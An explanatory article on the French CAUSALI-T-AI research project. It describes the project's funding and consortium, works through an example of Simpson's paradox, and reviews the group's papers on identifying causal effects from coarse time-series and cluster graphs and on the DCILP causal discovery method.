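# CAUSALI-T-AI: the French research project on causality for trustworthy artificial intelligence

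## The project, its consortium and its research questions

CAUSALI-T-AI is a French public research project on causal modelling, the part of statistics and computer science that tries to work out what causes what. The name is short for "CAUSALIty Teams up with Artificial Intelligence". The National Research Agency (ANR) funds the project from 2023 to 2029, under grant ANR-23-PEIA-0007, as one of the first nine projects of PEPR IA, France's national research programme on AI. According to its home page, the project is made up of applied mathematicians and computer scientists who want to apply machine learning to the hard problems of causal modelling.

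Most machine learning systems learn correlations, which are enough to predict one thing from another but not to predict what happens when someone intervenes. Doctors and engineers usually want to know the effect of an intervention.

Marianne Clausel, a professor at the Université de Lorraine since 2017, leads the project. Her *Main recent academic projects* lists three partner teams: APTIKAL, at the Grenoble computer science laboratory (LIG), and TAU and CELESTE, both at the Saclay centre of Inria, the national institute for computer science. In *Welcome on Marianne's website*, she calls the APTIKAL researchers former colleagues and still close friends.

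Most of the published work comes from Grenoble. Emilie Devijver, of the Grenoble laboratory, co-wrote five of the six papers that the project lists as its own, and her colleague there, Eric Gaussier, co-wrote four. These papers are mainly about causal graphs for time series, such as the readings of many sensors over months. The sixth paper comes from Saclay, where Shuyu Dong and Michèle Sebag (a member of TAU) worked with five researchers from the Japanese company Fujitsu on learning very large causal graphs. Clausel is not an author of any of the six. The list gives authors without their teams, so it is not clear from the list what CELESTE, a team in mathematical statistics, has contributed.

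### How the programme chose its projects

PEPR IA belongs to the second phase of the French national AI strategy. Three public research bodies, CEA, CNRS and Inria, run it. The most candid account of its beginnings is *PEPR IA*, a web page from LISN, the Saclay computer science laboratory to which one of the programme's founders belonged. The government gave the three bodies two months to set up a programme. (LISN dates the mission letter to December 2022, which must be a mistake for 2021, since ANR had the first project outlines by mid-March 2022.) Three organisers, one from each body, ran what LISN calls "an express national consultation" and received 252 responses. With five outside experts, they reduced the responses to nine topics, each with enough research groups to sustain a project.

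One consortium per topic then wrote a proposal outline of a few pages. A committee of independent experts approved the nine outlines in early summer 2022, and ANR approved them in the autumn. The consortia submitted full proposals in March and April 2023 and, after some discussion, all had contracts by that autumn.

CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), the press release for the launch, calls this an open procedure. It was open in that anyone could answer the consultation, but according to LISN, no rival proposals on causality competed at the end, and the organisers also had to respect "delicate institutional and geographical balances". The project's place among the nine therefore shows that French researchers considered causality important and that experts found the plan sound, but it is weaker evidence that this was the best plan on offer. The programme later used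 a call for proposals to fill further places, and ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025) lists projects on the mathematics of deep learning that were selected this way.

The programme has 73 million euros over six years. According to CNRS slides (2024), about 43 million goes to the nine projects and their 50 partners, about 12 million to chairs meant to attract researchers to France, and about another 12 million to later calls. CNRS does not break the 43 million down by project, but an equal split would give each a little under 5 million. The same slides list CAUSALI-T-AI under "causality and learning", next to a sister project, FOUNDRY, which aims to develop a new theory of robustness, including robustness to changes in the environment. The two projects overlap, since causal models are also supposed to provide robustness.

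According to CAUSALI-T-AI's *Workshops* page, the members held an informal kick-off at Saclay on 20 October 2023 and the official one online on 23 April 2024, a month after the whole programme was launched in Grenoble. PEPR IA announced a review of the first nine projects for 22 to 24 June 2026 in Rennes. The review's timetable, *Planning*, lists three sessions on trustworthy AI without naming the projects that presented in them, and it contains no assessment of CAUSALI-T-AI.

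### A treatment that looks harmful

A small invented example can introduce nearly all the concepts the project's papers rely on. Two thousand patients have the same illness, half mildly and half severely. Doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Recovered | Not treated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 (90%) | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
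| All | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1,000 | 760 (76%) |

Overall, 54% of treated patients recover, against 76% of untreated patients, so the treatment looks harmful. But within each of the two groups, the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher for treated patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables. Severity makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely, so the two would be correlated even if the treatment had no effect.

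A *causal graph* records this as a drawing. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly causes the second. This example has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery and treatment → recovery. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A *structural causal model* underlies the graph. It is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Here, treatment depends on severity and noise, and recovery depends on treatment, severity and noise. *DCILP* (Dong, Sebag and colleagues, 2024) adopts the simplest version, in which each equation is a weighted sum of the causes plus a noise term, and each arrow corresponds to a nonzero weight.

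Write z for severity, x for treatment and y for recovery. If the graph is right and the noise terms are independent, the probability of any combination of the three is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on its direct causes:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

The middle factor is the doctors' habit of treating severe cases. Now suppose that a health authority orders treatment for everyone. This is an *intervention*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x): somebody sets the treatment from outside, and severity no longer has any say in it. In the model, the equation for treatment disappears and a constant takes its place. The factor P(x | z) drops out of the product, and everything else stays as it was. Summing what remains over the two levels of severity gives the adjustment formula:

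P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, so P(z) is 0.5 for both. If all are treated, the recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. If none are treated, it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60%, so the treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points.

The raw figures go wrong because they compare a mostly severe treated group with a mostly mild untreated one. Their formula is the adjustment formula with P(z | x) in place of P(z). Only one in ten treated patients is a mild case, so the raw figure for the treated group is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 54%. Nine in ten untreated patients are mild cases, so the figure for that group is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 76%.

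Here severity is an *adjustment set*, which means that once an analyst accounts for it, observational data are enough to compute the effect of the intervention. This is easy to see with three variables but not with thirty, where analysts can use a graphical test called the back-door criterion. *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (Assaad, Devijver and colleagues, 2023) starts from this criterion. A back-door path is any route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow *into* the treatment, whichever way its other arrows point. A set of variables passes the test if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the treatment affects.

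The second condition can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that nurses had recorded severity a week *after* the treatment, so that the treatment could alter it. The arrow would then run from treatment to severity, making severity one of the routes by which the treatment acts. Adjusting for it would be a mistake. If there were no other confounder, 54% and 76% would be the correct answers, and the treatment would be harmful. The table is the same under both readings, so no amount of data of this kind can settle which is right without knowledge of the causal graph.

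The test that links a causal graph to the data, *d-separation*, defines when a route is "blocked". A variable in the middle of a route normally lets association through, and holding it fixed blocks the route. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows of the route point into, which blocks the route unless it or one of its effects is held fixed. (If a hospital admits people for either of two unrelated illnesses, the illnesses will look related among its patients, since a patient without the first probably has the second.) If a set of variables blocks every route between two others, those two must be independent when the set is held fixed. In the treatment example, if there were no arrow from treatment to recovery, treated and untreated patients of equal severity would recover at the same rate. Their rates differ, so the arrow must exist, unless the difference is due to sampling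 error.

An effect is *identifiable* if the graph and the observational data determine it. In Assaad and colleagues' terms, a single formula without any "do" must give the right answer. If nobody had recorded severity, for example, the effect would not be identifiable, because the analyst would have only the 54% and the 76%, which fit a harmful treatment as well as a helpful one. Assaad and colleagues exclude this case by assuming causal sufficiency, which means that no pair of variables has a hidden common cause. This is a strong assumption, and in most real applications nobody can check it from the data alone. They also assume that every combination of values has a nonzero probability of occurring. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the table would not show how severe cases fare untreated.

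### The four research directions

In the example, the graph was known, the important variable had its own column, the data came from the same patients the question was about, and the counts were large. The four research directions on CAUSALI-T-AI's home page roughly correspond to cases where one of these conditions does not hold.

*Stable causal modelling* deals with scarce data and with whether data can determine the model at all. The recovery rate of untreated severe cases is estimated from 100 patients, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10 patients it would be about 15, more than the benefit of the treatment. Learning the graph is harder, partly because different graphs can imply the same independences. With two variables, for example, X → Y and Y → X fit equally well unless the analyst assumes something more about the form of the equations or the noise. Assaad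 and colleagues point out that for time series, no existing method is guaranteed to recover the full graph from a finite sample. Nearly all the papers on the project's list belong to this direction or the third. Some cover estimating effects from summary causal graphs, which leave out time lags, and others cover learning graphs from data, which is called causal discovery.

*Learning of causal representations* starts from the fact that raw data seldom come in the form of causes. A lung scan, for example, is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything that a doctor cares about. The aim is to learn higher-level variables, such as severity, that are useful for prediction and also stand in real causal relations. Julius von Kügelgen, a guest at CAUSALI-T-AI's annual workshop in August 2025, presented an application to biology, predicting what an untried drug or genetic change will do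 to a cell. He acknowledges in his abstract that the approach requires rich experimental data. Another guest, Urmi Ninad, discussed a simpler version of the same difficulty. Researchers often average many measurements into one variable to make them manageable, and without experiments it is hard to know whether the averages still behave like causes. None of the six listed papers has causal representations as its subject.

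The consortium uses *causal inference* to mean both transferring a model from the setting where researchers built it to others and designing interventions that reach a given goal. The example extends to the first problem. If four in five patients at a second hospital are mild cases, and patients of equal severity respond as they did at the first, only P(z) changes, and the formula gives 82% recovery with treatment and 72% without. A program that had learned only that "treated patients do worse" would fail there if the doctors used different criteria to choose whom to treat. Someone has to justify the assumption of equal response for each new hospital. On the second problem, Mats Stensrud warned the August 2025 workshop that decision rules learned from data carry no formal guarantee of outperforming human decision-makers such as doctors. A doctor may be acting on information that is not in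 the records.

The home page describes *causal learning in uncertain environments* in a single line, so what the topic covers is partly a guess. The project's events suggest that at least part of it concerns how far to trust a causal graph. In a September 2025 talk listed in CAUSALI-T-AI's *Seminars and reading group*, Jonas Wahl said that an algorithm that learns a graph has usually used most or all of the data, which leaves little for testing the result. In March 2026 the project held a joint workshop with a French research network on uncertainty quantification. An abstract on the workshop's page, CAUSALI-T-AI's *When UQ meets causality*, states that causal discovery algorithms rest on strict assumptions that complex real situations rarely meet, and raises the question of whether voting among experts could help.

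### Events and the ECLAIRE group

Several members of the consortium worked together before the project was funded. From February to September 2023, CNRS's centre for AI and science, AISSAI, supported a series of schools and conferences on causality in Paris, Grenoble and Saclay. Leite, one of the organisers, lists Clausel, Gaussier, Devijver and Sebag among the others, and they became the core of the consortium. Since then the project has run or contributed to roughly half a dozen events of a day or more, including a day on causal inference for data scientists with the insurer MACIF in June 2024 and a Franco-German school in October 2025. SCAI's *Winter School on Causality and Explainable AI* describes the school as a course for master's and doctoral students.

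The newest offshoot is ECLAIRE, a working group that first met on 24 March 2026. Devijver leads it with Pierre-Henri Wuillemin of the Paris laboratory LIP6. The project advertises the group, but it belongs to GDR RADIA, a national research network on AI. GT ECLAIRE lists four subjects for the group: learning causal graphs, computing the effects of interventions, explaining the predictions of AI systems by their causes, and applications in machine learning. The third subject hardly appears in the titles of the project's own papers.

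### Which papers count as the project's

As of May 2026, CAUSALI-T-AI's *Publications* page listed six papers, four from 2024 and two from 2025. Two are about estimating effects from summary causal graphs. Two are about learning causal graphs, one from time series and the other with very many variables. Of the remaining two, one is about comparing the causal graphs of two populations, and the other is about tracing faults in IT systems to their root causes.

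A place on the list does not mean that the project paid for all of the work. Assaad and colleagues first circulated their paper in October 2023, the month of the informal kick-off, so much of the research must have come earlier. Daria Bystrova, the first author of two of the six papers, held a postdoctoral position from November 2023 on a separate Grenoble chair in causality, which MIAI (2024), the local AI institute, describes as its own. In French research, several grants often fund one person's work, so any count of "results of the project" is rather imprecise.

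The list is also incomplete. For example, it omits *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025), on causal graphs whose nodes are groups of variables, even though the paper's acknowledgements cite grant ANR-23-PEIA-0007 alongside a second French grant.

A paper is tied to CAUSALI-T-AI if it is listed on the project's publication page or cites the project's grant number in its acknowledgements. Members' papers that do neither are part of their other work, and they have plenty. Clausel, for example, has also taken part since 2023 in CLearDeep, another ANR project, and in a project with the agricultural research institute INRAE. Guest talks at project workshops show what interests the consortium, but the results presented are the guests' own.

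## Estimating effects when the causal graph is only partly known

The adjustment formula requires a causal graph, and in most applications nobody has a complete one. A kidney specialist may be sure that high blood pressure damages the kidneys and that damaged kidneys raise blood pressure, without knowing whether either effect takes a day or three weeks. An economist may know that consumption drives investment, but not which household's spending affects which firm. These experts can draw a coarse graph, which is compatible with many detailed ones. Much of the project's theory is about when a coarse graph is enough to estimate an effect.

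An effect is identifiable from a coarse graph only if a single formula without a "do" gives the right answer for every detailed graph compatible with the coarse one. A formula that works for most of them is not enough, because the analyst doesn't know which detailed graph is true.

Checking the detailed graphs one by one is usually impractical. If a cause can act after zero, one, two or three weeks, or at several of these delays, each arrow between two series stands for 15 possible combinations of delays. A coarse graph with ten such arrows and no cycles then stands for 15^10, or about 577 billion, detailed graphs.

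### Three graphs for the same time series

The *full-time causal graph* is the most detailed way to draw the causal relations among a set of time series. It has one node for each series at each time step. An arrow from X at time t−2 to Y at time t means that X directly affects Y two steps later. No arrow runs backwards in time, and the graph has no cycles.

The *extended summary causal graph* has two nodes per series, one for the present and one for the past. It shows whether X affects Y within the same time step, later, or both, but not how much later. The *summary causal graph* has a single node per series, so X → Y means only that X affects Y at some delay, possibly zero. This graph can contain cycles. If blood pressure affects the kidneys a week later and the kidneys affect blood pressure a week after that, arrows run both ways between the two nodes. A series whose past affects its own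 future has an arrow to itself.

Ferreira and Assaad (2023) write in *Identifiability of Direct Effects from Summary Causal Graphs* that experts can usually draw the summary graph but have difficulty with the full-time graph because they are unsure of the delays between causes and effects.

Two series are enough to show how much this loses. Take weekly measurements of creatinine (X), a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys work badly, and of blood pressure (Y). Suppose that each depends on last week's values of both, and that one of them also affects the other within the same week. The summary graph has arrows in both directions and an arrow from each series to itself, whichever way the same-week arrow runs. With invented numbers, the data might follow these equations:

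X_t = 0.3 X_{t−1} + 0.3 Y_{t−1} + u_t

Y_t = 0.2 X_{t−1} + 0.4 Y_{t−1} + v_t

The noise terms u and v are normally distributed, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each week. The same-week arrow has to account for this correlation. If it runs from X to Y, then v_t is 0.5 u_t plus independent noise. If it runs from Y to X, then u_t is 0.5 v_t plus independent noise. The data have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no sample, however large, can settle which is right. But the effects differ:

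| Effect of raising creatinine by one unit | If X → Y within the week | If Y → X within the week |
|---|---|---|
| On blood pressure the same week | 0.5 | 0 |
| On blood pressure a week later | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

Last week's blood pressure makes the effect a week later difficult to estimate. In the first case, creatinine acts partly through it, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. In the second case, blood pressure is a confounder and the formula has to adjust for it, so no single formula is correct in both cases.

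An analyst can sometimes use data to work out the direction of detailed arrows, and *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs* (Loranchet and Assaad, 2026) gives conditions under which this is possible. In the creatinine example, every possible lag-one arrow is present, so there is no missing arrow to use in an independence test.

### Which effects can be identified

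An extended summary graph would have resolved the example, since it shows the same-week arrow. Assaad and colleagues proved in 2024 that total effects are always identifiable from such a graph if there are no hidden common causes and causal relations don't change over time. They adjust for everything that could be a direct cause of the treatment, which includes the same-moment causes shown in the graph and all past values of the delayed causes, up to the longest possible delay. Every back-door path enters the treatment through one of its direct causes, so this set blocks them all, and it contains nothing that the treatment affects. However, the set can be large, since ten delayed causes with delays of up to 20 weeks already add 200 variables.

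For summary graphs, they could only give conditions. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, the effect is zero. Otherwise, the effect is identifiable unless it meets one of two obstacles:

- X lies on a cycle with another series, and the cycle does not pass through Y. This matters for every delay except zero.
- An unblocked back-door path leads from X to Y in the summary graph, and every series in between is one that X affects. The exception is when X and Y directly cause each other and the delay is exactly one step. The effect is then still identifiable, as long as Y lies on no other cycle and has no arrow to itself.

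In the medical example in their paper, they conclude that, without hidden confounding, the effect of creatinine on blood pressure a week later is identifiable, and so is the reverse effect. Both are identifiable only because their graph has no arrow from either series to itself. It is hard to believe that a patient's blood pressure this week does not depend directly on last week's.

An analyst who left out the self-arrows would adjust for the values of both series from the week before the treatment, but not for blood pressure in the treatment week. With the invented numbers, the estimate would be 0.4, but the true effect is 0.2 if the same-week arrow runs from blood pressure to creatinine. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. All the identification results for coarse graphs have this weakness, because they assume the coarse graph is correct.

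The conditions are also easy to misapply. In another example, Assaad and colleagues consider an apartment with a radiator in the living room and state that the effect of the living room's temperature on the office's is identifiable at any delay. But in their description, the living room and the kitchen heat each other, which is a cycle that does not pass through the office, so their theorem seems to cover only the effect within the same hour.

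Assaad and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings describes the theorem's conditions as necessary and sufficient. A corrected version repairs one of the conditions and claims only that they are sufficient. An effect that fails the conditions might still be identifiable, because the back-door criterion can miss valid adjustment sets.

### An exact test for adjustment

In *Complete Characterization for Adjustment in Summary Causal Graphs of Time Series*, Yvernes, Devijver and Gaussier (2025) replaced these conditions with an exact test, which also covers several interventions at once, but only one outcome. They look for a *common* adjustment set, one for which the adjustment formula is correct whichever detailed graph is true.

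They first collect the variables that it might be wrong to adjust for. A variable belongs if, in at least one compatible graph, it lies on a causal route from a treatment to the outcome or is an effect of something on such a route. The treatments do not count. The total effect is identifiable by common adjustment if and only if no compatible graph contains a back-door path that has no collider and, after leaving the treatment, stays inside the collection. If this condition holds, adjusting for everything outside the collection except the treatments gives the correct effect.

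In the creatinine example, last week's blood pressure is in the collection because creatinine may act through it. If the same-week arrow instead runs from blood pressure to creatinine, a back-door path connects last week's creatinine to this week's blood pressure through last week's blood pressure. The analyst cannot block this path, so the effect fails the test.

"Complete" here means that when an effect fails the test, no single adjustment set works for all the compatible graphs. Other formulas can sometimes still identify the effect, but Yvernes and colleagues leave these to future work. No formula can do so in the creatinine example, because the two graphs fit the same data and give different effects. Belciug, Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, cite the completeness result as proof that the 2024 conditions were complete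 for adjustment after all.

The exact test still requires that there are no hidden common causes. It comes in two versions, with and without the assumption that causal relations keep the same direction over time. With this assumption, fewer graphs are compatible, so more effects can pass the test.

The test is also fast, with a pseudo-linear running time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the summary graph. On an ordinary laptop, the program took about a second for random graphs with 100,000 nodes. Much of the saving comes from how the test handles back-door paths that fork, meaning that they start from a common cause and run down to both treatment and outcome. In the version without constant directions, the test can look for each half of such a path separately, because if one compatible graph contains one half and another contains the other, some compatible graph must contain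 both. The version with constant directions takes a few more checks.

Estimating an effect is harder than determining whether it can be estimated. Yvernes and colleagues simulated a linear system with a true effect of 0.25 and used 500 data points per estimate. With the true full-time graph, the average estimate was 0.245, with a standard deviation of 0.036. With the summary graph, the results were about as good when the assumed maximum delay was no more than about 50 steps. At 53 steps, the adjustment set had 376 variables, and at longer assumed delays the estimates became more variable and eventually biased. The real delay was a single step, so the estimates got worse because the method didn't know the delay. These results come from one simulated system, so they are little guide to performance on real data.

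Belciug and colleagues, a Paris group that includes Assaad, address this weakness. The 2024 paper gave two adjustment sets for each identifiable effect. Belciug's group simplifies the conditions, adds a criterion that finds many more valid sets, and chooses among these, seeking the most precise estimate in large samples.

The exact test is on CAUSALI-T-AI's publication list, although the paper's acknowledgements cite grant ANR-23-PEIA-0006, one digit away from the project's own number.

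### Groups of variables that cause each other

A time series is a group of variables, one for each moment, and coarse graphs are also useful for other kinds of group. For these, researchers usually study macro effects, which result from setting every variable in a group at once, whereas the results above concern micro effects, where the intervention is on one series at one moment. For whole time series, Ferreira and Assaad (2025) showed in *Identifying Macro Conditional Independencies and Macro Total Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* that Pearl's standard rules for removing a "do" from a formula find every identifiable macro effect, even when there are hidden common causes.

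For groups of variables in general, Anand, Ribeiro, Tian and Bareinboim introduced *Cluster-DAGs* in 2023. Each node is a cluster of variables. An arrow from one cluster to another means that at least one variable in the first directly causes at least one in the second, and a dashed two-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause. The expert doesn't need to know the arrows inside a cluster. However, Anand and colleagues required groupings that create no cycles between clusters, a condition called partition admissibility.

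*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (November 2025) removes this requirement. Yvernes is the first author, and his co-authors include Ribeiro, from the original four, and Clausel, the project's leader.

Cycles between clusters arise easily. Suppose cluster A contains two blood pressure readings and cluster B contains one creatinine reading taken between them. The first blood pressure reading affects creatinine, which affects the second blood pressure reading. The three variables form no cycle, but the clusters cause each other (A ⇄ B). This coarse graph requires one A variable to cause B and B to cause the other A variable. If the same A variable were both a cause and an effect of B, the detailed graph would contain a cycle. For the same reason, two clusters of one variable each cannot cause each other.

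Pearl's rules, the *do-calculus*, allow three kinds of step. In the cluster version, W, X, Y and Z are groups of clusters:

1. Drop an observation: P(y | do(w), x, z) = P(y | do(w), z).
2. Replace an intervention with an observation: P(y | do(w), do(x), z) = P(y | do(w), x, z).
3. Drop an intervention: P(y | do(w), do(x), z) = P(y | do(w), z).

Each step is valid if X and Y are d-separated in a graph with certain arrows removed. For rule 2, for example, these are the arrows into W and the arrows out of X.

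Removing arrows from a coarse graph with cycles leaves it compatible with detailed graphs that cannot occur. For example, removing the arrows out of B in A ⇄ B leaves A → B. In the detailed graphs, one A variable still causes B, but the new coarse graph also allows both A variables to cause B, which was impossible before the cut. An analyst who cuts first and unfolds the graph afterwards therefore has to guard against these impossible graphs, and may reject valid steps.

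The 2025 solution is to unfold first, using two graphs. The *unfolded graph* contains every arrow that could occur in some compatible graph, up to the numbering of variables within clusters. It may contain cycles, because some of these arrows may not be able to occur together. The *canonical compatible graph* is a single valid detailed graph that can be laid over any other compatible graph without creating a cycle. It is built by numbering the variables in each cluster and drawing each arrow between clusters from the first variable of the source cluster to the last variable of the target cluster. For A ⇄ B, this gives A₁ → B → A₂. No other arrow between the clusters is possible, so the two graphs are identical in this case.

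The analyst then searches the unfolded graph for what the paper calls a *structure of interest*, which is a path plus, for every collider on it, a chain of arrows from the collider to a variable that is held fixed. A collider with such a chain lets association through. The path and chains are treated as one object because each might exist in some compatible graph even though together they form a cycle. A structure connects X and Y if it touches both, if every node with no outgoing arrow in the structure is in X, Y or the fixed variables, and if it contains no other fixed variables. In an ordinary causal graph, a structure connecting X and Y exists exactly when d-separation fails.

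A structure found in the unfolded graph counts only if laying it over the canonical graph creates no cycle. The rule holds in every compatible graph exactly when no such structure counts. In Pearl's version of Rule 3, the arrows to remove depend on the detailed graph, which is unknown. The cluster version instead adds a condition that excludes structures whose arrows end in X, since an intervention on X can matter only through arrows that leave it.

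In the blood pressure example, for the effect of setting creatinine (B) on the blood pressure readings (A), rule 2 fails because A₁ → B remains after the arrows out of B are removed, and rule 3 fails because of B → A₂. Both rules should fail here, because the coarse graph does not show which reading came first. Both orders fit the same data, but setting creatinine changes a different reading in each. A doctor who knows the order should put the readings in separate clusters.

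A cycle does not always have this result. In one of the paper's examples, any structure connecting Z and Y for rule 2 would have to contain A₁ → B₂ → Z₁, while the canonical graph contains Z₁ → A₁. These arrows form a cycle, so the structure doesn't count and P(y | do(z)) equals P(y | z).

### Three variables per cluster, and what remains open

The unfolded graph can become very large, because two clusters of 1,000 variables have a million possible arrows between them in each direction. But the rules give the same answers if the analyst treats every cluster of more than three variables as having exactly three, so there are at most nine possible arrows in each direction between any two clusters.

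Three variables per cluster are enough, roughly because arrows can be moved within a cluster. If a cluster's variables are numbered so that later ones never affect earlier ones, an arrow leaving the cluster can start from an earlier variable instead, and an arrow entering it can end at a later one, without creating a cycle. A variable in a structure can have only three roles: arrows only leave it, arrows only enter it, or it passes influence along. Variables with the same role can be merged by moving their arrows, so one of each is enough. In March, Yvernes (2025) had needed four variables in *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles*. Three is the minimum because in some graphs, cutting to two would hide a real dependence.

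The number of variables in a cluster matters when the cluster is small. If the analyst overestimates it, the rules remain *sound* (every step they permit is valid in all compatible graphs), but they may forbid some valid steps. If the analyst underestimates it, the analysis leaves out some possible graphs, and the rules may permit a false step. An analyst who doesn't know a cluster's size can safely assume it has three variables.

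The rules are also *atomically complete*, meaning that any single step they don't allow fails in at least one compatible graph. The five authors had not proved global completeness, which would mean that an effect is not identifiable if no sequence of steps removes the "do". They also left open the case of interventions on single variables inside a cluster, which are often what a doctor or an engineer has in mind.

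*Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs* (Ferreira and Assaad, 2025) answers part of the first question. It reports that the ordinary do-calculus is complete for cyclic cluster graphs if the cluster sizes are unknown or if every cluster has more than one variable. The related *Identifying macro causal effects in a C DMG over ADMGs* describes the graphical pattern that marks an effect as non-identifiable. The difficult case is a graph with known cluster sizes and at least one single-variable cluster, as in the blood pressure example.

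*From Local to Cluster* (Li, 2026) builds on the three-variable reduction with a method that also learns the clusters from data. Li proves only atomic completeness and defines every effect as an intervention on whole clusters, so the method leaves both questions open.

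## Learning causal graphs from data and tracing faults with them

An analyst needs at least a coarse causal graph to use the adjustment results, and experts cannot always draw one. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the graph from data. The other four papers on the project's list all depend on causal discovery in some way.

The number of possible directed acyclic graphs grows very fast with the number of variables. There are 25 for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10^18 for ten, so no program can try them all.

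Many graphs also fit the same data equally well. If smoking damages the lungs and lung damage causes coughing, then smoking and coughing are independent among people with equally damaged lungs. The same would hold if both arrows were reversed, or if lung damage caused both smoking and coughing. These three graphs form a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. But if smoking and asbestos both damage the lungs and are otherwise unrelated, lung damage is a collider, and no other graph of these three variables implies the same independences.

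Data are usually scarce too. A thousand variables have about 500,000 variances and covariances, and a researcher may have to estimate them all from a few thousand samples.

### The main families of method

*Constraint-based* methods use independence tests. The best known is the PC algorithm, which starts with every pair of variables connected. It deletes a connection if the two variables are independent given some set of others, then uses colliders to find the directions of the connections that remain. The algorithm relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if, for example, a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it equally by another.

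*Score-based* methods such as GES score each graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra arrows, and search for the graph with the best score. NOTEARS and its refinement DAGMA turn this search into a smooth optimisation problem, with a term that penalises cycles.

*Noise-based* methods can sometimes find the direction of a single arrow. Suppose that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that Y is X plus independent noise, which is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we predict Y from X, the error is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear guess is Y/2, and the error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. This error depends on Y, which shows that Y to X is the wrong direction. If X and the noise are both normally distributed, the errors are independent in both directions, and the method cannot determine which is right.

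### DCILP: one small graph per variable

The project's main paper on discovery, *DCILP*, splits a large problem into small ones. Dong and colleagues first estimate each variable's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the rest. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and its "spouses", the other direct causes of those effects. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, the inverse of the covariance matrix has a zero wherever two variables are outside each other's blankets. Estimated entries are never exactly zero, so DCILP discards the small ones, using a threshold that it picks from 20 candidates.

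In the second phase, DCILP runs an existing discovery algorithm on each variable together with its blanket. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and a set of ten variables needs far fewer samples than a set of a thousand. But common causes may lie outside the set. If shipyard work leads to both smoking and asbestos exposure, shipyard work is outside the blanket of lung damage, so the algorithm will wrongly connect smoking with asbestos. DCILP therefore keeps only the arrows that touch the central variable.

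The third phase reconciles the small graphs by integer linear programming, which means choosing whole numbers, here zeros and ones, to maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. B_ij is 1 if i causes j, V_ijk is 1 if i and j both cause k, and S_ij is 1 if i and j are spouses. In the simplest version, the weight w_ij is the number of small graphs (0, 1 or 2) that contain the arrow i → j. The program maximises

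Σ w_ij · B_ij

under constraints that include these four:

1. B_ij + B_ji + S_ij ≥ 1 if i and j are in each other's blankets. One must cause the other, or they must share an effect.
2. S_ij ≤ Σ_k V_ijk. Spouses need at least one shared effect.
3. B_ik + B_jk ≤ 1 + V_ijk. If both i and j cause k, the program must record k as a shared effect.
4. V_ijk ≤ S_ij. Variables with a shared effect are spouses.

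If i and j are not in each other's blankets, S_ij is 0. The program also excludes arrows that appear in none of the small graphs, and pairs of arrows running in opposite directions.

In an example graph, asbestos and smoking both cause lung damage, which causes cough. The Markov blanket of cough contains only lung damage, so the run for cough includes just two variables, too few to determine the direction of the arrow between them. If that run arbitrarily returns cough → lung damage, while the run for lung damage, which includes all four variables, returns lung damage → cough, the two arrows count equally in the objective because each has weight 1.

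Asbestos and smoking are in each other's blankets, but no small graph connects them, so by constraint 1 they must be spouses. By constraint 2 they need a shared effect, and lung damage is the only one available, so the arrows from both into lung damage are certain. Asbestos and cough are not in each other's blankets, so constraints 3 and 4 allow only one of them to cause lung damage. Since asbestos does, the other arrow must run from lung damage to cough, and the total weight is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

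### How fast and accurate DCILP is

Dong and colleagues mainly measure accuracy by the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows in the estimated graph. They generated random graphs, simulated data from linear equations and reported medians over three to five runs. The sparse graphs below have 1,000 variables, about 1,000 arrows and 10,000 samples. The scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have very many connections, have 800 variables, about 2,400 arrows and 16,000 samples.

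| | Sparse: SHD | Sparse: time | Scale-free: SHD | Scale-free: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | 1,522 | 629 s | 2,444 | 12,063 s |
| DCILP-ges (DCILP using GES) | 79 | 328 s | – | – |
| DAGMA | 3.4 | 8,554 s | 7 | 22,953 s |
| DCILP-dagma (DCILP using DAGMA) | 46 | 273 s | 914 | 3,406 s |

DCILP greatly improves on GES in the sparse case, though part of the gain may come from the scoring, since GES leaves some connections without a direction. DCILP is faster than DAGMA but less accurate. In their abstract, Dong and colleagues report "at most a slight loss of accuracy on synthetic problems". That description fits the 46 errors in a graph of 1,000 arrows, but not the 914 errors in one of 2,400, where a quarter of the arrows that DCILP-dagma reported were wrong. When Dong and colleagues supplied the true blankets, the SHD was still 879, so bad blankets were not the main cause. A likelier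 cause is that the most connected variables have large blankets, so their local problems aren't small.

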